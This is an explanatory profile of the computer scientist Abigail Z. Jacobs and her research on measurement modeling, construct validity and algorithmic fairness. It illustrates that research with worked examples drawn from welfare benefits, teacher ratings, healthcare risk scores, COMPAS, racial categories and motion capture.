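# Abigail Z. Jacobs on measurement, construct validity and the evaluation of AI systems

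## From network science to measurement, 2011–2020

Abigail Z. Jacobs is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies measurement, or how institutions and the software they use turn ideas such as creditworthiness, fairness or risk into numbers. She argues, mostly with coauthors, that nobody can observe these things directly, so every number used to represent them rests on assumptions, and that much of the harm people attribute to biased software arises when the number doesn't match the idea it is meant to represent. Since 2024 she and her coauthors have applied the same argument to the tests developers use to judge generative AI systems.

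Jacobs earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and Mathematical Methods in the Social Sciences at Northwestern University. She received her doctorate in computer science from the University of Colorado Boulder, with a 2017 dissertation comparing social networks across organizations. Between 2015 and 2017 she also worked at Microsoft Research in New York as an intern and consulting researcher. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Berkeley's Haas School of Business and belonged to the university's Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group. According to her homepage, she joined the University of Michigan in 2019, where the School of Information currently lists her as assistant professor of information and of complex systems. Her first publication, in 2011, was a paper on prediction under changing conditions, and for some years most of her papers were about networks: parasites in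 food webs, the growth of Facebook, and informal ties inside firms.

### Inferring groups from ties

One piece of that early work shows the kind of reasoning involved. A stochastic block model is a standard statistical tool for finding groups in a network. It supposes that each member (a person, a team, an airport) belongs to one of $K$ groups that nobody has recorded, and that the chance of a tie between two members depends only on their groups. Write $z_i$ for the group of member $i$, $\theta$ for the table of tie probabilities between groups, and let $A_{ij}$ equal 1 where a tie exists and 0 where it does not. The probability of the whole observed network is then

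$$\Pr(A \mid z, \theta) = \prod_{ij} \theta_{z_i z_j}^{A_{ij}} (1 - \theta_{z_i z_j})^{1 - A_{ij}}$$

and fitting the model means searching for the grouping that makes the observed ties least surprising. Take four pupils, Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan, where the only friendships are Ann–Ben and Cat–Dan. Suppose friends are likely within a group (probability 0.8) and unlikely across groups (0.1). Putting Ann with Ben and Cat with Dan gives the data a probability of $0.8^2 \times 0.9^4$, about 0.42. Putting Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan gives about 0.0003. The first grouping explains the friendships some 1,300 times better, although no one ever observed a group.

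Most real ties also have a strength, such as a number of messages or passengers. Analysts commonly discarded it by picking a cut-off and counting everything above it as a tie and everything below as none. In *Adapting the Stochastic Block Model to Edge-Weighted Networks*, Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset (2013) showed how this can hide distinct groups. For example, if two sets of ties have strengths centered on 35 and 65, each with a variance of 25, a cut-off of 50 leaves 0.1% of the first set and 99.9% of the second above it. With a variance of 2,500, the shares are 38% and 62%, and the block model tends to treat the difference as chance and merge the groups.

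Their remedy, the weighted stochastic block model, keeps the strengths. For each pair of groups, it estimates a distribution of tie strengths, such as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, where the older model estimated a single probability. *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks* (Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset, 2014) extended this to sparse networks, in which most pairs have no tie. The extended model distinguishes three meanings of a zero in the data: two members have no tie, they have a tie of strength zero, or the pair was not observed. It leaves out the unobserved pairs. A parameter, $\alpha$, sets how much the fit depends on the existence of ties ($\alpha = 1$) and how much on their strength ($\alpha = 0$). With continuous strengths, if two tiny groups share a few ties of identical strength, the estimated variance falls to zero and the likelihood breaks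 down. A Bayesian prior prevents this by adding the equivalent of a few imaginary observations for every pair of groups.

The most instructive test used a network of the 32 professional American football teams in the 2009 season, with a tie between any two teams that had met, weighted by their average score difference. When the model sorted the teams into four groups based on who had played whom, it recovered the structure of the league's conferences and divisions. When it was fitted to the score differences alone, it grouped the teams by skill and mixed the divisions together; the teams in one strong group outscored those in the weaker groups by 11 points on average. Both groupings correctly describe the season, and the analyst's choice of $\alpha$ determines which one the model produces.

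Aicher and colleagues also hid a random fifth of the pairs in five other networks and predicted them. The weighted model predicted the strength of the missing ties better than every alternative, and was about as accurate as the older model at predicting whether a tie existed. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, its mean squared error on that second task was 0.0156 for American airports, compared with 0.0158 for the older model, and 0.1167 for scientific collaboration between nations, compared with 0.1138.

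Measurement in the social sciences works the same way. A researcher observes incomes or test answers and infers something unobserved, such as social standing or ability. Statisticians call both the hidden groups in a network and the hidden trait "latent". In the slides for the talk *Measurement as governance*, Jacobs (2021) placed social networks and measurement side by side under the heading of measuring social structure. But researchers could check the block model by running it on an invented network with known groups, or by comparing its output with the football league's own divisions. Poverty and fairness have no known correct answers to check against, so confidence in a measurement of them has to come from another source.

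### Constructs, proxies and error

Computer scientists got the vocabulary for this problem largely from *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Jacobs and the Microsoft researcher Hanna Wallach. A *construct* is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness. *Operationalization* turns a construct into something measurable. The simplest way to do this is to choose a *proxy*, an observable quantity used in the construct's place. A *measurement model* is a statistical model of how the construct is assumed to relate to the data.

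Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, because it looks like a case where no assumptions are necessary. Let $h$ be a person's true height and $\hat{h}_n$ the $n$-th reading from a ruler. Then

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the error of that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, their average shrinks as readings accumulate. With a true height of 170 cm and independent errors of typically 1 cm, the mean of 25 readings will typically miss by only 0.2 cm. But the even scatter is itself an assumption. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and men do so more often and by more. If a group of men adds 3 cm on average, then averaging a thousand of their reports yields a very stable figure that is 3 cm too high, and a comparison between men and women inherits the difference. There are also choices that no ruler can settle. Shoes matter for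 whether someone will hit a door frame, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may be the relevant quantity.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure because it can't be observed directly. People usually use income as a stand-in. If $s$ is status, $i$ is income and $\hat{i}$ is recorded income, this assumes both that $s = i$, meaning status is the same as income, and that $\hat{i} = i$, meaning the record contains no error. Jacobs made the general point on a slide that read "All proxies are measurement models," but people who use income this way seldom write down either equation. The first fails for an artist with a low income and a large inheritance. The second can fail even when the payroll data are accurate, as it did in the British benefits system.

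### The Universal Credit case

Universal Credit is a monthly payment that replaced six British social security benefits from 2013 onward. Its software reads wages from the tax authority's payroll records and reduces the benefit as earnings rise. It adds up the wages that arrive within a one-month assessment period, which starts on the day the person submitted the claim, regardless of how often the person is paid. Jacobs and Wallach took their example from Human Rights Watch (2020). If someone earning £1,000 a month is paid on March 30 and April 29, and both dates fall within one assessment period, the system records a monthly income of £2,000.

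Under the rules in force in 2020, each pound of earnings reduced the benefit by 63 pence, after an allowance that some claimants could keep in full. The misreading therefore cost such a claimant up to £630 in a single month. Because twelve monthly wages have to fit into twelve periods, a period with two paydays implies another with none, but that later period only partly makes up the loss because its allowance goes unused. With an allowance of £300, two correctly measured months bring deductions of £441 each, or £882 in total. A month read as £2,000 followed by a month read as zero brings a deduction of £1,071 and then none. The claimant loses £189 overall, and has to get through the first month on £630 less than expected.

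The longer report on the same research, Human Rights Watch's *Automated Hardship*, opens with a single mother in London, "Janet R.", whose first payment in March 2020 was £388, about £1,000 short of what she needed for rent, bills and two children. The system had calculated her February earnings as twice her regular wage. When she telephoned, the agent told her that the system was working exactly as it was supposed to, which was true in a sense, because every wage in the record was real. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to fix the flaw, but only for people with a regular monthly salary. Human Rights Watch interviewed 35 people, 14 of them claimants, which is enough to establish how the fault worked and what it did to the people it affected, but not how many of them there were.

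A routine check that requires no theory of poverty and no data on outcomes would have exposed the problem. *Construct reliability* is the extent to which similar inputs yield similar measurements, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have taken one claimant's wages, moved the start of the assessment period from day to day, and checked whether the measured income changed. For a person on £1,000 a month, it would have jumped to £2,000 on some start dates.

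*Construct validity* is the extent to which measurements are meaningful and useful measures of a construct, and it is always a matter of degree. A system could record monthly pay perfectly and still wrongly estimate how much support a household needs, because pay doesn't include debts or help from relatives. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias. They divide validity into seven aspects, each with its own questions.

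Psychologists first developed these ideas for tests of personality and ability, where they faced the problem of having no independent standard to check scores against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that in such cases the evidence for a test has to come from whether its scores behave as the theory of the construct predicts. Samuel Messick later widened validity to include the social consequences of using a test. In political science, Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) separated a broad concept from the explicit definition a researcher adopts, and both from the indicators and scores that follow. The later work on generative AI uses this scheme. *Measurement and Fairness* draws on Messick and the psychologist Jane Loevinger, among others, but cites neither the 1955 paper nor Adcock and Collier.

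### The 2020 tutorial on "bias"

In January 2020, before that paper appeared, Jacobs presented these ideas to computer scientists in a ninety-minute tutorial called "The Meaning and Measurement of Bias: Lessons from NLP". NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. She gave the tutorial with Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Wallach at the main academic conference on fairness in computing, now called FAccT. According to the chapter list on Class Central's *The Meaning and Measurement of Bias*, the recording covers height and income, then word counts and the risk of reoffending, and finally language systems.

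Researchers in the field had by then produced many measures of bias, which the abstract on ACM FAccT's *Hands-on Tutorials* page describes as different and "occasionally incomparable". The abstract names three areas of application. In work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, bias usually meant that the numbers for an occupation were closer to those for "he" than to those for "she". In machine translation, it could mean that a system turned a gender-neutral pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. In hate speech detection, it often meant that software flagged harmless posts by one group more often than those by another. Because the first is a distance, the second a pattern of wrong or arbitrary word choices, and the third a gap between error rates, a team that halves one cannot say what that is worth in terms of the others. Different people could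 also be harmed in each case.

Word embeddings were the tutorial's first language example, and they show what the vocabulary of measurement adds. In a well-known method from 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction in the embedding, then scored other words by their position along it. Suppose "nurse" scores −0.3 and "surgeon" +0.2. The method subtracts each word's component along that direction, which brings both scores to zero, and the embedding counts as "debiased". In measurement terms, the score is an operationalization, and the method sets it to zero by construction. The construct is still undecided. It might be the spread of demeaning stereotypes, or the lower ranking of women's applications by a hiring tool built on the embedding. A zero score is evidence about either only if someone has shown that the score tracks it. There was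 already reason to doubt that it does, because Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that words with the same gender stereotype still cluster together after such treatment, so "nurse" remains close to the same words as before.

The presenters concluded that debiasing techniques had "obscured the specific harms whose measurements they implicitly aim to reduce". This criticism concerns what the techniques can claim. A technique could still help in a particular application, once somebody has named the harm and checked that the technique reduces it. Measurement modeling makes the choice of harm visible so that others can dispute it, but it does not make that choice for them. The field was slow to take this up. Four years later, *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, which also draws on construct validity and reliability, still found it often unclear what measures of bias in language models actually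 measure.

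## The Measurement and Fairness paper, 2019–2021

Jacobs and Wallach circulated *Measurement and Fairness* as a preprint in December 2019 and published it at the FAccT conference in March 2021. They argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study result from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. For example, a school district wants to know how effective its teachers are and buys a formula that estimates this from pupils' test scores. Once officials treat the estimate as effectiveness, they stop checking whether the two differ, and a teacher can lose their job because of an inaccurate score.

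According to Jacobs and Wallach, computer scientists tend to conflate constructs with their operationalizations because measurement modeling is largely missing from computer science. Computer scientists usually test a model on out-of-sample prediction, or how well it predicts cases outside its training data, but a model can pass that test while predicting the wrong quantity. Quantitative social scientists typically check reliability and validity, and much of the paper works out what those checks would have revealed about systems already in use.

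### Teacher scores and reliability

Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher adds to pupils' academic progress. A widely used one is EVAAS, from the software company SAS. Without its indices for subject, grade and year, its core equation is

$$y_i = \mu + \sum_t w_{it}\,\tau_{it}$$

Here $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s test score, $\mu$ is the district average, $w_{it}$ is the share of the pupil's teaching time that came from teacher $t$, and $\tau_{it}$ is that teacher's effect on the pupil. The sum covers current and earlier teachers. Suppose the district average is 60 and a pupil scores 66 after two years with a different teacher each year. If the model attributes two of the six extra points to last year's teacher, it attributes the other four to this year's. The equation has no term for a private tutor or a new baby at home, so their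 effects are included in the teacher effects or the random error.

A measure has *test–retest reliability*, a form of construct reliability, if it gives similar results over time when the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach take the case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. They read the jump as a sign of a mismatch between the construct and the score, since an experienced teacher's effectiveness is very unlikely to change that much in a year. One teacher's results cannot show how common such jumps are. A district could find out by comparing all its teachers' scores across two years, but it would have to allow for real change, because some new teachers improve quickly.

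### Seven aspects of validity

Validity has no comparable single check. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it, drawn from political science, education and psychology. One of these, content validity, has three parts.

| Aspect | Question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Gross errors |
| Content: contestedness | Does the construct have several meanings, and which one does this measure use? | One meaning standing in for all of them |
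| Content: substantive | Does the measure include everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | Missing or foreign ingredients, such as status measured without wealth |
| Content: structural | Does the formula combine the ingredients the way they relate in reality? | A wrong formula with the right ingredients |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with validated measures of the same construct? | Parts of the construct that one measure misses |
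| Discriminant | Do the scores follow some other construct more closely than they should? | Another construct mixed into the scores |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things that the measure leaves out? | Scores that are of little use, or that work for some groups only |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Scores that contradict what researchers know about it |
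| Consequential | What does using the scores do to the world, and do we want that? | Harm to the people scored, and changes in how others behave |

Most of the systems in the paper would pass the "sniff test" of face validity, so passing it proves little. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a Northpointe product, scores American defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending, defined as a new arrest within two years. This definition is a problem for content validity because police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. A test of convergent validity would probably not reveal the problem. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those of rival products because the rivals also use arrests.

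### Care costs and care needs

The healthcare case shows how the aspects apply to a single system. American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product predicted the cost of a patient's care and used that prediction as a measure of the patient's need for care. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, of whom 18% were Black.

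The product would have passed the checks that developers normally run. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Costs and needs also correlate strongly overall, so a check of convergent validity might well have found no problem.

Asking about substantive validity would have raised the problem before anyone collected data, because the cost of care depends on both how ill people are and how easily they can get treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The score therefore also failed on predictive validity. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

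Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18% figure as evidence about discriminant validity, since the scores reflected access to care, which in the United States differs by race. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so the program over-represented them by head count, and the figure looks low only in relation to illness. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill, the Black share rose to 46.5%. A discriminant check therefore requires knowing enough about the subject to form a prior expectation of how closely two constructs should be related.

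The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total costs, 21.0% under the one that predicted avoidable costs, and 26.7% under the one that predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

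This is the best evidence for the thesis of *Measurement and Fairness*, because the predictors and the training process stayed the same and only the operationalization changed. However, it comes from existing records, and Obermeyer and colleagues were still planning to build the improvement into the product when they published. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

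Another possible remedy is to combine several imperfect indicators in a measurement model. Kraus and Kern (2024) tried this in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, with simulations based on the healthcare case. One measurement equation for both racial groups gave smaller prediction errors within groups and better calibrated scores than separate equations did. Separate equations put each group on its own scale, which removes even real differences in average health between the groups.

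### Fairness as a contested construct

Jacobs and Wallach then apply the same analysis to fairness, which they call *essentially contested* because it has several meanings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Most fairness measures in computing compare numbers between groups within a single system. The philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes four understandings of equal opportunity, and Jacobs and Wallach judge that such comparisons could capture at most one or two of them. A comparison of error rates leaves out past injustice, so equalizing those rates would do little to remedy it.

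This view changes how some well-known technical disputes look. Group fairness means treating groups similarly, and individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. A firm that hires 30% of its male and 30% of its female applicants meets one group standard even if it ignores the best-qualified women. Mathematics cannot determine how much the individual woman's experience should count. Individual fairness also requires a definition of which people are similar, which is contested too.

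The best-known dispute is about COMPAS. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica showed that the software wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants, and made the opposite error more often for White defendants. They wanted the error rates to be equal, which is called *error-rate balance*. Northpointe replied that Black and White defendants with high scores reoffended at the same rate, which is called *predictive parity*. Both statements can be true, as an invented example shows. In each group the software flags 60% of the people who will reoffend (a false negative rate of 0.4), and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend (a precision of 0.6).

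| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Will reoffend and flagged | 30 | 18 |
| All flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. The general relation, which Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is

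$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

where FPR is the false positive rate, $p$ is the group's rate of reoffending, PPV is the precision and FNR is the false negative rate. If $p$ differs between groups and the other two terms on the right do not, the false positive rates have to differ. One could raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 16 more people. Precision there would then fall to 18 out of 46, or 39%, and a flag would mean different things in the two groups. As Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain, the two criteria are compatible only in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of reoffending.

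Jacobs and Wallach conclude that ProPublica and Northpointe held different understandings of fairness, that their dispute was about values, and that conducting it in mathematical terms hid the choice from the people it affected most. This seems right about the disagreement that remains once everyone accepts the arithmetic. But both sides also used re-arrest to measure reoffending, which raises an ordinary measurement question. Suppose 60% of each group really reoffends, and the police arrest five in six of group A's reoffenders but only half of group B's. The recorded rates will then be 50% and 30%, as in the table, and policing will have produced the gap that makes the two criteria conflict. People who agreed about values would still need to know whether that had happened.

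### Accurate measures and unjust purposes

One objection to the thesis is that an accurate measure can still do harm. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, write that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system unsolved. The objection also applies to the healthcare case. The program existed partly to save money, and predicted cost is a reasonable measure for that purpose. If the hospital had openly set out to find its most expensive patients, the measure would have matched the goal, but sicker Black patients would still have missed out on the program.

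"Measurement and Fairness" lists consequential validity as the last aspect of construct validity. Assessing it means asking how the measurements shape the world and what world we wish to live in. Jacobs and Wallach hold that we should not use measurements in a context where doing so would compromise values we want to uphold. One of their examples is a kitchen designer who measures people's standing height correctly but installs a counter that a wheelchair user cannot reach.

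That reply works only if consequences are part of validity, and some measurement theorists deny that they are. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition the designer's tape measure is valid, and the mistake is in the kitchen. The definition is hard to apply to contested constructs, though, since it is unclear that "fairness" refers to a single attribute that could cause anything. James Popham (1997) thought testers should study consequences but objected to making them part of validity. Cizek (2016) argued that the prevailing definition of validity, which goes back to Samuel Messick, is itself flawed. These objections reflect a practical worry that someone who treats validity and consequences as one question may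 reject a sound measurement because of a bad decision, or accept a poor one because the results were welcome.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that consequences are evidence about what a score means, and so form an aspect of construct validity. He opposed treating "consequential validity" as a separate type. For example, one group might do badly on a science test and lose places on a course as a result. If the questions were needlessly hard to read, the scores partly measured reading, and the harm is evidence of a fault in the test. If the scores correctly described what people knew about science, the harm is a problem of social policy.

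Drawing this distinction concedes part of the objection about unjust purposes, because it leaves some harms outside measurement. The rule in *Measurement and Fairness* goes further than Messick's, since it prohibits using measurements with unacceptable consequences, whatever the cause. Shepard (2016) defends the broader tradition, in which validity covers critical aspects of how people use a test. She argues that an official definition of that kind obliges those who disagree to say when they are departing from it.

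The central thesis does not depend on which side is right. Someone who accepts only the narrow definition can still criticize the healthcare score, because it reflected access to care as well as illness, and can still object to a teacher score that jumps from 6 to 96. They would give up the claim that injustice alone makes a measurement invalid, but they could still oppose the unjust use on moral grounds. Jacobs and Wallach also link only "many" harms to measurement, which leaves room for harms unrelated to it.

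### Later work on fairness

Fairness researchers have since turned parts of this framework into procedures. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) builds a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's scores to each outcome and calculates the log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to what happened. The model passes if its losses are reliably larger for the outcome it should not predict.

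Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would have above-median first-year grades. The model passed for gender and failed for race, which was the best-predicted of four outcomes for 91% of the students. The failure is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were White. Even a score with no information about race would, once recalibrated, give everyone a 93% chance of being White, for an average loss of about 0.25. The corresponding loss for an outcome that splits the students in half is 0.69. A second model, trained to remove information about race, also failed, although its scores correlated only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the original.

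A measure that does not depend on group size gives better grounds for concern about the original model. The model scored a randomly chosen White student higher than a randomly chosen non-White student 89% of the time. It scored a randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades 63% of the time. For COMPAS, the test did not show that the scores predicted re-arrest better than they predicted being under 25. Coston treats such a result as inconclusive and adds that passing the test would not make a system fair. The test also takes the permitted outcome as given, so it cannot detect the problem with using arrests to represent crime.

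Other researchers have worked on the definition of fairness. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, ask anyone who measures unfairness to specify three things: the benefit or harm at stake, the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference in treatment, and the morally arbitrary factors that cannot. A system $h$ is then fair if

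$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

for every level $d$ of the decisive factors and any two values $s$ and $s'$ of the arbitrary ones, where $F^h$ is the distribution of the benefit or harm $b$. Take a chatbot that helps people write job applications. If the benefit is the quality of the letter, the decisive factor is work experience and the arbitrary factor is the applicant's name, then two equally experienced applicants with different names should have the same chances of a good letter. Someone might object that fluency in English should also count as decisive. Truong and colleagues do not settle such disagreements, but their scheme requires each side to state its choice before it measures anything.

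## Measurement as a form of governance, 2021–2026

Deciding that work experience justifies a better application letter, but fluency does not, partly decides who gets the job. Jacobs (2021) makes this argument more generally in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*. Software constantly operationalizes constructs such as creditworthiness, the toxicity of a comment or the quality of an employee, and every operationalization rests on assumptions. Those assumptions are decisions that reflect values. Once an organization uses the resulting scores to hire, pay or exclude people, the assumptions work as rules for those people, although hardly anyone involved thinks of this as rule-making.

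Jacobs gives the example of a hiring or promotion tool that uses a person's average pay over the past three years to represent employee quality. Suppose a man and a woman do equally good work, but he earned $80,000, $84,000 and $88,000 and she earned 10% less each year. His score is $84,000 and hers is $75,600. If the firm promotes him to a job paying $100,000 while her pay rises at its usual rate to $82,800, their next scores are about $90,700 and $79,200. The tool treats the pay gap as a difference in quality, and the promotion increases that difference from $8,400 to about $11,500.

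Jacobs separates decisions inside a system from decisions about it. Inside a system, designers decide who falls into which category. If they store gender as one of two values and open accounts only to people who choose one, they have decided who can join. Decisions about a system concern whether to call it fair, robust or ready for use. If a speech recognizer gets 95% of words right for newsreaders and 75% for people with strong regional accents, even a technical-sounding label like "robust" depends on whose speech the developers put in the test. Jacobs warns that calling a system fair under a narrow definition can make inequality worse, simply by labeling unequal results "fair".

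### How measures change what they measure

A measure can also change the thing it describes. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Education researchers call this effect "washback" when incentives attached to a test lead to teaching to the test. Suppose a district judges teachers by mathematics scores, and a school moves three hours a week from science to mathematics. Scores rise from 60 to 66. The district records this as better teaching, but the school has only changed its timetable, and its pupils know less science.

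This feedback loop limits what anyone can establish before a system goes into use. A developer may show that a score tracked effectiveness in last year's data, when nobody had a reason to try to raise it, but the relationship can break down once the district starts firing people based on their scores. For this reason, Jacobs singles out consequential validity, along with content validity, as especially useful for finding hidden decisions.

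In the 2021 argument, "governance" is broad enough to include both naming a button "Like" and setting a cut-off for benefits. The argument gives no rule for telling which of these decisions the public should have a say in, though Jacobs's next essay on the subject came closer to giving one.

### Public agencies and "relevance"

In 2022 Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, applied the argument to government in *The Hidden Governance in AI*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. American agencies must invite and consider public comments before adopting most new rules. Jacobs and Mulligan discuss a tool that finds the relevant comments, picks out new information and suppresses duplicates. Sorting comments by relevance means ranking them according to somebody's definition of relevance.

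Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments on a draft rule, staff have time to read only the top 500, and software scores each comment by how closely its vocabulary matches the rule's. Law firms' comments will score well, while a comment from a tenant who describes in everyday words what the rule would do to her building may never be read. If 5,000 people send the same letter and the software keeps one copy, the designer has also decided that the number of people who send a comment doesn't matter. That choice may be defensible, but no official made it. A decision that people could once see and contest is now made in the design of the software, possibly by an outside vendor. Procurement often makes this worse, because it gives the public no chance to comment on the design and limits what the agency itself can find out.

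As a remedy, Jacobs and Mulligan propose using measurement modeling as a working procedure. The agency's own specialists work with the technical staff to write out the concept, how the system operationalizes it, and the assumptions linking the two, which they then test for reliability and validity. For EVAAS, the teacher-scoring software, this would raise the question of why districts with few resources systematically get lower scores. If the exercise reveals a concept that the law leaves undefined, defining it is a policy choice that the agency should open to outside experts and the public, for example through notice and comment or co-design exercises.

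Jacobs and Mulligan name two clear candidates for public input: decisions that turn an ambiguous word such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, and decisions to prefer false positives to false negatives or the reverse. This claim is more usable than the one from 2021, because it would cover a benefits cut-off but probably not the name of a button. However, they describe no agency that has tried the procedure, and an agency can write out the assumptions of a purchased system only if the vendor discloses them.

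### Racial categories in fairness research

Researchers make such choices too, and two studies that Jacobs coauthored examined how often they state them. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) looked at the field most concerned with discrimination. Amina Abdu selected papers from the 2018–2020 FAccT conferences whose abstracts used words such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" and whose text dealt with race. She excluded five extended abstracts and coded the remaining 60 papers line by line, recording how the researchers defined race, what reasons they gave and which values they appealed to.

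Of the 60 papers, 24 never formalized race, and 12 left the categories abstract for later users to fill in. The other 24 used 14 different schemes. Eleven contrasted Black and white people, and eight used more than two categories, in nine different combinations. None used the US census scheme exactly. Only three of the 24 disclosed how they classified multiracial people: one labeled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one excluded them. Nine of the 24 gave a reason for their categories. Some reasons were about convenience, such as an algorithm that accepted only two groups. In one paper, the researchers had no data on sensitive attributes, so they used the first two-valued variable in the dataset instead.

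The choice of racial classification scheme can decide the result. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants, 20 of 50 Black applicants and 40 of 50 Asian applicants. An analyst would find equal approval rates of 60% when comparing white with non-white applicants, but 60% against 40% when comparing white with Black applicants. Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could hide discrimination by picking the scheme that shows parity.

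They accept that different settings may call for different categories, but they want every justification to explain why the categories are relevant to the setting. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) later proposed "CIRCSheets", a framework for documenting these choices. The 2023 study covers one conference in its early years and relies on a single coder. It also counts only what researchers wrote, so it can't show how many published findings would change with different categories.

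### Motion capture and the eight cadavers

*The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024), for which Jacobs was one of three principal investigators, traces one set of assumptions across several decades. Motion capture systems use cameras or body-worn sensors to infer how a skeleton moves. To calculate the force on a knee, they also need the mass and center of gravity of the thigh and calf. Researchers can't observe these directly without invasive procedures, so they estimate them with formulas. The most influential formulas came from research for the US Air Force on cockpit design, in which a scientist named Dempster dismembered and measured the bodies of eight older white men.

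The team reviewed 278 papers, dating from the 1930s onward, and recorded which errors each one examined and how. Later researchers defended their own formulas by showing that the results agreed with Dempster's, and comparison with an accepted reference became the normal way to validate a system. The papers on validation since 2000 show how far it has displaced other checks:

| Check | What researchers compare | Share of papers |
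|---|---|---|
| Concurrent validity | The new system with an accepted one | 97% |
| Reliability | Repeated measurements of the same person | 31% |
| Construct validity | Often, groups the system should be able to tell apart | 15% |
| Subgroup validity | Accuracy for different kinds of people | 12% |
| Robustness | Results as conditions change | 9% |

Researchers called their reference a "gold standard" in 62% of the papers. A system that passes a comparison with a reference can later become a reference itself. GAITRite, a walkway with pressure sensors, correlated strongly but imperfectly with a Vicon camera system in 2005. In 2017, another team used GAITRite as the gold standard for testing shoe insoles. Of the 29 papers that checked subgroups, 18 compared healthy people with people who had a particular health status. Four compared the sexes, and two compared body types or weights.

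As with COMPAS and its rivals, agreement between two systems cannot reveal an error they share. Suppose the reference system and the new one both put each thigh at 10% of body weight, but the true figure for a woman of 80 kg is 12%. Both assume 8 kg where the thigh weighs 9.6 kg, so they agree perfectly, but both underestimate by a sixth the force needed to move it. Durkin and Dowling, cited in the review, found that these body measurements vary significantly between groups defined by age and gender. Even so, some systems that many researchers regard as gold standards still rely on Dempster's figures.

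No one had to decide that eight old men should represent everybody, because each team checked its work only against earlier work. The review documents missing checks but did not measure harm to anyone. The cadaver data matter mainly where a system calculates forces, so an animator who needs only joint angles has no use for the mass of a thigh.

### Evaluations and the authority of standards

In 2023 and 2024 Jacobs also helped run workshops on measurement for AI safety and on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) considers who gains power when governments rely on tests of AI systems. It argues that companies and policymakers give these tests unearned authority by talking about them as though they were standards.

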